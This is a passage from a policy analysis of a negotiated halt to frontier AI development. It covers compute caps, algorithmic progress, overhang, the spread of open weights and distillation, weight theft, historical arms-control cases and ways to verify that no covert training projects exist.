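where A is the factor by which methods multiply the value of training compute, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The number λ measures how much more progress extra compute brings, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, methods improve half as fast, and the cap with threefold progress lasts 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

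The model forecasts time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI expects the growth of its own compute to slow after about 2028. If it does, the model predicts that AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

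The paper has better evidence for the link between training compute and capability than for the other half of its model, the assumption that experiments drive the improvement in methods. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the developers used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for the amount of data. This comparison doesn't test the assumption about experiments, which is the part that matters for a research ban, and the researchers don't claim that their evidence is decisive.

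If the assumption is right, a halt that froze the compute available for experiments would slow research a great deal. Suppose methods are improving at a logarithmic rate r when the halt begins and E never grows again. Solving the equation shows that after t years they have improved by a factor of

(1 + βrt)^(1/β)

This grows much more slowly than an exponential. If β is 0.5, methods that have become 100 times better improve at a tenth of the original rate. The table starts from threefold progress and shows how many years it would take to use up each margin.

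| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | 10-fold margin | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harder) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 56 |
| 1 | 8 | 90 | 909 |

A government can't work out which row applies to it from past growth rates, because they give only the ratio of λ to β. Nobody should plan on 909 years, but even a modest β makes a large margin last much longer. That is a good reason to set the cap low at the start instead of planning to lower it later.

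The model leaves out labour, so it may exaggerate the effect of a freeze. Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, where freezing compute would only halve the long-run rate of progress if labour and compute mattered equally and labour kept growing as fast as compute had been growing. A halt would probably reduce the number of human researchers, but people could use existing AI models for research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that designing better algorithms is intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early, which could make progress even faster than it is now. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would stop applying if AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

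The highest estimates may also overstate how fast the compute needed would fall under a cap. MIRI's figures of 16-fold to 60-fold measure how much less compute developers need to match something a larger model has already done. Those developers know the capability is possible and can train smaller models on the larger one's answers. Under a halt, nobody would build the larger model first. Someone trying to create dangerous AI below the cap would be attempting something new with less compute than anyone had expected it to need, and would probably progress more slowly than developers who are catching up.

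### A new method that needs little compute

Average rates are less useful if progress comes in jumps. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A thought researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then be of little use.

The history of the transformer gives this worry some support. If a cap has a thousandfold margin, a discovery that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352 leaves a margin of only 2.8-fold. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, the cap then fails within a year. Even with research slowed to a tenth of that pace, it fails in a little over nine years, instead of the 63 calculated from the average rate. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be about one in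 three.

But the transformer saved that much only at large scale. A discovery with the same property would help less on a small cluster, and researchers limited to small experiments might not recognise its value. The danger would come from a method that was much better even at small scale. The scaling experiments show that such a method would be unlike the largest discovery so far, but they don't rule it out.

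The amount of hardware in the world affects how dangerous a breakthrough would be. Plan A deliberately holds back methods while letting compute grow, so a company that found an easy improvement to its methods could run it immediately on an enormous number of chips. Under a freeze on chips, it would have much less hardware to run on. One participant at first dismissed this worry because a small model might have limited abilities however well it learned, but withdrew the objection after noticing that Plan A lets compute grow.

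### Whether governments could slow research

The participant who feared a more efficient algorithm wanted governments to restrict the spread of knowledge about AI. Only people with a security clearance would have access to advanced work, and passing it on would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each have officials in the other's laboratories. The participant cited American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons as precedents. Another participant cited cryptography as a counterexample, since American export controls failed to keep it from spreading in the 1990s.

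The argument for secrecy is that fields advance when researchers share their ideas. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their companies on it. Plan A would instead use compulsory publication to make better methods less profitable. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks of AI and check developers' safety claims. Another objection was that if only Washington and Beijing had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run superintelligence without the other knowing. The advocate of secrecy agreed that this would still be very bad, and said the restrictions were mainly meant to delay the discovery of such an algorithm.

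Openness may not slow research much on its own. The first company to use a new method still has an advantage until others copy it, and some researchers prefer to work where they can publish. According to a participant in a podcast with one of Plan A's authors, the author accepted that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation, "instead of just trusting the transparency to do enough on this."

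A sceptic in the discussion wrote that regulators would not "slow down progress more than 2x this way". The same reader had imagined an Indian company's vague paper slipping past the regulators. In that story, the American regulator has only 200 staff, can't grow much faster than doubling each year, and is busy with complaints about bias and data centres that harm fish. The sceptic expected firms and countries willing to bend the rules to come out ahead, but had more confidence that governments could control chips, factories and the machines inside them, because these are physical objects.

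Plan A aims for less than a complete stop to research. It accepts that methods will still improve somewhat, partly because researchers probably can't learn to control AI without also learning how to make it better. The scenario would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips, and away from new model designs that anyone could use after reading a paper.

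How long a fixed cap with a thousandfold margin would last depends heavily on who is right about the factor of two, as this table shows.

| Original rate | No slowing | Slowed by half | Slowed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 63 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 7.7 | 39 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17 |

If the sceptic is right, a cap would have to fall repeatedly for a halt to last even fifteen years. A halt of several decades needs research to slow by closer to a factor of ten.

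The sceptic's argument is strongest against a system like Plan A's, in which officials decide which new techniques to allow while a rich industry keeps inventing them. A general ban would leave officials fewer decisions and drive away much of the money and talent. But the ban would have to cover more than algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports evidence that most of the measured gain may come from better training data. A company forbidden to study new model designs could still pay experts to write better examples, and inspectors would have trouble telling this apart from ordinary work adapting a permitted model for customers.

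### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Opponents of pausing fear that a compute overhang would cause a sudden jump in capabilities when a halt ends. AI Impacts measures an overhang by how much leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if the rules allowed it. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion estimated that after five years, a $1 billion training run might cost $10 million or even $1 million. This fits the measured rates fairly well, since the cost would fall to about $1.1 million if hardware improved 1.3-fold and methods threefold each year.

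However, even if training runs become cheaper during a halt, capability may not immediately jump to where it would have been without one. AI Impacts contrasts two simple possibilities. In one, developers catch up with the old trend as soon as the halt ends. In the other, they resume at the old speed from where they stopped, so a five-year halt delays everything by five years. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had already tried one of 10^27. During a halt, they would also miss the revenue, investment and research help that better models would have brought them.

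AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases in which something external stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. It covers several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 further case studies.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years. But the record never quite returned to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

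Other cases fit less well. Optical cables and particle accelerators stopped improving for a time and then improved quickly, but they stopped because engineers had reached the limits of existing designs. Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, while other industries became more efficient. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

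AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. The input may also stop improving because the banned technology was one of its main uses. Even people who want to deregulate nuclear power hope to make reactors only about ten times cheaper, back to 1960s prices. They don't expect the roughly million-fold drop that would bring prices to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

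The search is good evidence that overhang isn't the normal result of stopping a technology, but weaker evidence about AI. Fast cars had little economic or military importance, so nobody had strong reasons to catch up quickly. If an AI halt collapsed, the United States and China might each spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to get ahead. Several of the explanations also depend on the halt being unpopular with investors or ending gradually. Most proposals let people keep using existing models, so demand for chips would remain high and chipmakers would have reason to keep improving their chips.

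### How much of the problem a freeze on chips removes

AI Impacts notes that a policy that makes compute more expensive doesn't create the same overhang as a cap on training. A moratorium on chip production goes further, because the stock stops growing and gradually wears out. But researchers can still discover better methods during the halt. The next table counts those methods as extra compute and shows how much the world's effective compute would grow over a ten-year halt if the stock of chips either doubled every year or stayed the same.

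| | Methods improve threefold a year | Research slowed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips double every year | 60 million times | 3,000 times |
| Stock of chips frozen | 59,000 times | 3 times |

The top row shows the overhang that Matthew Barnett and other critics of a pause fear. A freeze on chips reduces it about a thousandfold, but if research continued at its old speed, the world would still have the equivalent of 59,000 times as much compute. The lower-left figure is probably too high, because freezing chips would also slow the experiments that research depends on. Methods would improve only about 42-fold in ten years if the compute for experiments stayed constant, according to Whitfill and colleagues' equation with β at 0.5.

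A freeze also has to cover chip research. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion called it a mistake for Plan S to let chip factories expand and engineers keep designing better chips while AI development was shut down. A few more decades of progress in chips would make the eventual race much faster and could leave the world worse off than if governments had never tried a halt. The participant would instead reduce the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient chips. If governments later resumed AI development, the shortage of hardware would limit its speed.

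*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists international limits on each country's stock or supply of AI chips, modeled on past arms reduction agreements, among the alternatives worth developing. These limits would help during the halt as well as after it, because the response window in Gan's model stops shrinking once compute stops growing.

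## How model weights and know-how spread

The leading actor's existing models and methods can still spread during a freeze on chips. Developers publish weights for anyone to download, and thieves copy private weights. Rivals train their own models on a leading model's answers. Researchers spread methods when they publish papers or change jobs. A halt closes only some of these routes, and it can't undo any spread that happened before it began.

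### How far behind the published models are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. Epoch AI measures the gap between the two with an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

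The method favors open models, because they counted as having caught up if they came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average score difference was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

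*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking skills of open and closed models. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

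How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind them at hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American tester, had earlier put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, eight months behind overall.

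| Source | Models that trail | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, all subjects, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects, April 2026 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, all subjects, since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |

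A halt that binds every important developer would stop new releases, but a leader that halts alone could not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing models. The US government does little to restrain open models even now. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but so far no open ones.

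### Why released weights set a floor

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or switch the model off. AISI points out that users of an open model can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private computers. During a halt, people would therefore still have at least the capabilities of the best published model, however strictly the halt is enforced.

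The minimum also rises, because people can improve a model after its release. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5 32B, a model that scored 47% on a set of difficult science questions. Four months later DeepSeek published a version trained further on answers from its own stronger model, R1. That version scored 62%. In Epoch AI's data, the first score matches the best closed model of February 2024, and the second matches one from September 2024. So DeepSeek gained about seven months of progress on this test without training a new model from scratch, though a single test can overstate how capable small models are.

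It took very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to pass on R1's abilities in this way. Training uses roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 33 billion weights the total is

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

A single H100 chip could do this in about nine days. MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, more than twelve times the compute this requires, so inspectors looking for large training runs would have no reason to notice it.

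Training on a stronger model's answers has limits. None of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched R1's own score of about 72%, and a version with only 1.5 billion weights scored 34%. To surpass the stronger model, developers would need other methods, such as letting a model learn by trial and error or giving it longer to work on each answer. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes from work of this kind after a model's release.

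People also find new uses for weights that haven't changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

Many models run on ordinary hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier on common tests. The true lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for those tests. Even so, officials could hardly search every home for graphics cards, so a halt has to begin before anyone publishes weights that others could cheaply make dangerous. If open models stay about half a year behind, a government that waits until the best closed model is dangerous has about that long to stop anyone from publishing an equally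 capable one.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also distill those models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies gained.

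Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilling well takes skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that researchers have often seen a model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, and calls this "fundamentally a research problem."

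Most proposals for a halt let people keep using existing models, which leaves distillation possible. The leader could slow it by offering its strongest model only to customers it has vetted, though it would lose revenue. A halt does limit what distillation can achieve, because the leader stops producing better models to distill.

### Thieves, papers and departing staff

A halt doesn't prevent the theft of model weights and may make it more tempting, since the leader's best weights stay valuable as long as nobody builds a better model. If six companies each had a 1% chance a year of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft within twenty years would be 70%. If governments kept the best model in a single place with the same yearly risk, the chance would fall to 18%, but far fewer people could use the model.

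Much of the risk of leaks comes from insiders. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers for China's benefit. Technical documents like the ones he took can help a rival build its own models even if it never obtains the leader's.

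Publication is easier to stop. A government that bans a line of research can also forbid people to publish new work on it, though earlier papers will stay in circulation. But rivals may need few details to reproduce a result. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that the result was possible helped these teams, and a halted leader would provide no more such demonstrations.

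Skilled people carry knowledge that papers leave out, and the leader currently benefits when they move. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay. A halt in one country would weaken that attraction, because anyone who wanted to build stronger models would have to go elsewhere. Paying researchers well to work on safety might keep many of them. If the halt covered every country with a serious AI industry, researchers who still wanted to leave would have few places to go.

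### Why copying dries up when the leader stops

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could compete: finding better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, and distilling the leader's models. Only the first could put the developer ahead. If the leader stops, the gains from the other two gradually run out, as they do in Gan's model.

Copying is also slower than it looks. A follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't learn what works just by watching the leaders.

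However, the flow wouldn't stop as soon as a halt began. Leading companies have unpublished methods and sometimes unreleased models, which could keep leaking for some time. The halt would also have to cover internal research, or the leader would keep adding to what others could steal.

If the follower does get ahead, the leader can copy it in turn. Epoch AI notes that developers with plenty of compute already learn from those with less, especially when the smaller developers publish their models. An American company that Moonshot overtook during a halt could download Moonshot's weights, if they were still public, and resume from there. Being overtaken would then set the company back much less than the budget view assumes. But Alibaba has recently tended to keep its models closed, and a Chinese company that had just taken the lead would have a stronger reason to do so.

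### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, the United States had a decisive weapon that the Soviet Union was working hard to get.

Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium version, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was close to a copy. Within a week of destroying Hiroshima, the Americans also published an official history, the Smyth Report, which showed other governments which methods of making bomb material had worked. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so even perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly only from four years to five or six. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, which took most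 of the time.

A follower with its own scientists can also keep advancing once it has nothing left to copy. After copying the American bomb, the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful one of its own design in 1951.

The United States tried to turn its monopoly on nuclear weapons into a permanent ban. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States didn't force it to accept.

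A few prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and it didn't know where all the Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack was wrong.

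American officials also believed they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. A leader that overestimates its lead by four years will put off hard decisions until the lead is gone. The American nuclear monopoly is one case and can't show what every government would do, but an American president trying to force an AI halt on China would, unlike Truman during the monopoly, face a country that already had nuclear weapons.

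### Skills that fade during a long halt

The atomic case also suggests that documents aren't enough. The Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had a good description of one, yet its full-scale effort took a year longer than the American one. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952.

In their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on this history and on interviews with American weapons designers. They argue that designing bombs depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Experienced designers pass it on by working with new ones, so if design work stopped for long enough, the skill would be lost. A later government would then have to reinvent part of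 the bomb instead of copying it, although knowing that bombs work would help.

Something like this later happened on a small scale. American factories stopped making a secret warhead material called Fogbank around 1989. When the government needed more, it had few records of the process and had lost almost all the staff who knew it. Engineers took years to make the material properly again, so the lost skill delayed production but did not end it.

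Training a large AI model probably depends on tacit knowledge too, judging by how much experimenting followers do even when they can copy. If a halt lasted twenty years, many of today's experts would retire or move into other work, and a country that wanted to break out would have to train new ones. This would weaken followers as well as the leader, and catching up might take longer in the later years of a halt.

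However, AI developers' skills would fade more slowly than bomb designers' skills. Engineers can store working code and run it again if they keep suitable chips. People could practise on small models that the halt allowed, and existing AI models could explain old code to newcomers. Those who obeyed the halt would also suffer most of the loss. A covert project would keep its people in practice while everyone else forgot, and the leader would need longer to restart after discovering it, leaving less time to respond. To prevent this, a government might pay a small team to stay capable of resuming development, though its rivals could easily mistake this for a plan to cheat.

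### Keep the research secret, or show everyone

If knowledge leaks and fades, governments have to decide whether to protect the knowledge that remains. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR employee, defends Plan A's publication rules, which would let outsiders read companies' training code and repeat their experiments.

The author had just helped to write a public report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to choose its questions for the companies in advance, so it had little chance of finding a danger that nobody had thought to ask about. The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers and could black out parts of them, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. If everything were public, researchers at competing companies could spot a broken rule immediately, even if officials had worded the rule vaguely. The author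 admits that this would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away a large part of the American lead over China.

A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion wants to slow the field by keeping researchers from sharing ideas. The commenter doubts that more information would persuade sceptics, since many of them have seen AI reach a level of power they once said it couldn't and still haven't changed their minds about the danger. But the commenter accepts that withholding knowledge from foreign governments would encourage them to invest more in their own research.

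A leader that halts alone will be caught sooner if it publishes its methods. If publishing them halved a six-month lead at once, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve, according to Gan's formula. When both sides have agreed to stop, the lead matters less and each side has more need to see what the other is doing. They could meet most of that need by giving each other's inspectors access without publishing anything, but independent scientists would then have to trust the inspectors. The case for openness doesn't extend to model weights, which Plan A would keep secret even from the researchers who work on the models.

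## Whether covert projects would be found and stopped in time

Inspectors can examine only the chips and sites they know about, so a government that wants to break a halt has reason to do the work elsewhere. It has to hide enough chips and finish before anyone finds and stops the project. A smaller stock of chips is easier to hide, but the work then takes longer, which gives others more time to find it.

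### How many chips a state could hide

According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's case for Plan A, about 99% of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The equipment to monitor those sites would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money is a small obstacle. But the 99% is the share of compute that governments could declare, and a government planning to cheat might not declare all of its chips.

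Plan A measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one H100. In its scenario, the stock is about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half is used for AI research. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the same team's earlier scenario, projected that the stock would start at 10 million and grow 2.25-fold a year for three years. A fourth year at that rate would bring it to about 256 million, roughly in line with Plan A's figure.

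The team's model of hidden sites estimates how much compute China could set aside without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China is competent at diverting them and the United States at carrying out Plan A. The estimate, with 80% confidence, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. Around the time of publication, the median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for later discovery. In the version of the story where China cheats, it has about 500,000.

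Half a million H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft agreement allows for one training run, in about half an hour. Kokotajlo thinks the hidden project still couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which would have hundreds of times as many chips. One reader objected that 1.5 million H100s might be enough to run over a million artificial minds, since by a common estimate the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A member of the team replied that chips, unlike better methods, can't leak to a covert project. That answers the worry that a covert project could keep up with the open ones, but it doesn't show that 1.5 million chips are too few to be dangerous.

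The range also depends on American competence, and the record on chip exports is poor. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, judges that smugglers are probably taking large volumes of AI chips into China and that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect. If officials don't know where the chips went before a halt, sales records will help them less once it begins.

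### What inspectors can detect, and when

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into confirming that known chips are doing what their owners claim and confirming that nobody is secretly using large amounts of compute. The working paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months and describes six layers of verification.

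| Layer | What it can detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | The same, from outside the chip | Some could fit existing chips; engineers still have to develop and test them |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Computing time that the declared work doesn't explain | Engineers still have to solve technical problems and build trusted clusters for the analysis |
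| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach, including a secret site | Nearly ready, but they depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any breach | Nearly ready, but they depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any breach | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that cheats could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. If a halt began soon, the search for covert projects would depend mainly on insiders who talked and on spies. Spying also needs to improve, and the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other country's help.

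Several weak layers of detection can add up to a useful deterrent. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of discovery within the response window is enough to make cheating unattractive. Three independent layers, each with a 12% chance, could provide that. The layers wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a state that frightened its scientists into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

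*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on a search for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at the start and use cameras to check that none left the declared sites. They could do this now if governments let them in. Most of the other methods the paper surveys need years of research. One exception is a type of tamper-resistant processor that engineers could probably design and test in less than two years, then attach to existing chips.

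Satellite images supplement these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise a large data centre from its halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Most of these are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less. A series of images also shows when construction began and whether the site is growing. In case studies of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, the images didn't always match the companies' announcements. But the method works best on sites that draw at least 50–100 megawatts, and images of a building's exterior don't show how many chips are inside or what they are computing.

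Power use is harder to disguise than a building's purpose. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, half a million would draw 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same compute would need less power.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors would also find a project that divided its training among many places, calling it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret" against a combination of methods. MIRI has an interest in that conclusion because its treaty depends on it. The claim also assumes that the treaty's monitoring is in place, so it barely applies to the first year or two, when inspectors would still be locating chips.

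Plan A predicts that covert projects will become easier to find. By 2040 in its scenario, governments are very confident that none exist, partly because scientists have invented reliable lie detectors and ways to audit computing without exposing private data. Inspectors can't count on either yet. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors, and that verification in general could expose secrets and concentrate power if left unrestrained.

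### Three weapons programmes that stayed secret

States have broken arms control treaties in secret before, and some got away with it for years.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the programme the treaty forbade. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent American scientists found this believable. The convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited some of the sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin ordered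 an end to the programme in April 1992. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the US government still doubts that Russia complies with the convention.

Iraq had also joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it let international inspectors visit its declared sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The inspectors didn't discover it during the 1980s, although some of the work went on at a complex they were visiting. After losing the Gulf War in early 1991, Iraq had to accept much more intrusive inspections. With information from a defector, inspectors found the enrichment equipment that June and documents about bomb design in September. They dismantled the programme over the next few years. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger rules that let its inspectors look beyond declared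 sites in countries that accept the rules.

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, and on 6 September Israeli aircraft destroyed it. Syria cleared away the remains and denied that it had been a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

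| Programme | Hidden for about | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 years (1972–89) | A senior defector | Private diplomacy, visits and an order to stop in 1992 |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 10 years (1981–91) | Defeat in war, new inspections and a defector | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Syrian reactor | 6 years (2001–07) | Photographs from inside | Israel bombed it within months |

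People on the inside, or their photographs and papers, were decisive in all three cases. This supports the layers that rely on people and fits Baker and colleagues' treatment of satellite images as a supplement. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet project, which casts doubt on the idea that large projects can't keep secrets. But nobody was tracking the Soviet Union's supplies item by item, and the inspectors in Iraq saw mainly what Iraq chose to show them. A halt with good control of chips would give inspectors much more evidence.

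The average time to discovery in these cases was 11 years. If discovery were equally likely at any time, the chance of it happening within the first year would be only 9%, far below Gan's 32%. For a 32% chance, inspectors would have to find projects after 2.6 years on average. Three famous cases are a poor sample because they leave out programmes that spies caught early and any that nobody has found. But they do show that discovery can come far too late to deter a state that needs only a year.

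### A hidden stock of chips that wears out

A state with few chips would probably need much longer than a year. How much longer depends on whether its methods improve faster than its chips fail. The following example uses assumptions throughout, including the level at which AI becomes dangerous, which nobody knows.

- **Hidden stock:** 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start, with no replacements.
- **Failures:** a fifth of the remaining chips stop working each year, leaving about a third after five years and a tenth after ten. This is close to the five-year working life suggested, without data, in the AI Futures Project discussion.
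- **Danger level:** the work that 100 million H100s could do in a year with the methods known at the start, or about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.
- **Methods:** the compute needed for a given result falls m-fold each year.

The project starts with a two-hundredth of what it needs. Each year it keeps 80% of its chips and gets m times as much from each one, so it reaches the danger level when

(0.8m)^t = 200, or t = ln(200)/ln(0.8m) years

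If m is 1.25 or less, the chips wear out at least as fast as the methods improve, and the project never reaches its goal. The table shows how many years the project would take with this stock of chips and with two others.

| Progress in methods | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 7.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Half that speed | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| A fifth | Never | Never | Never |
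| A tenth | Never | Never | Never |

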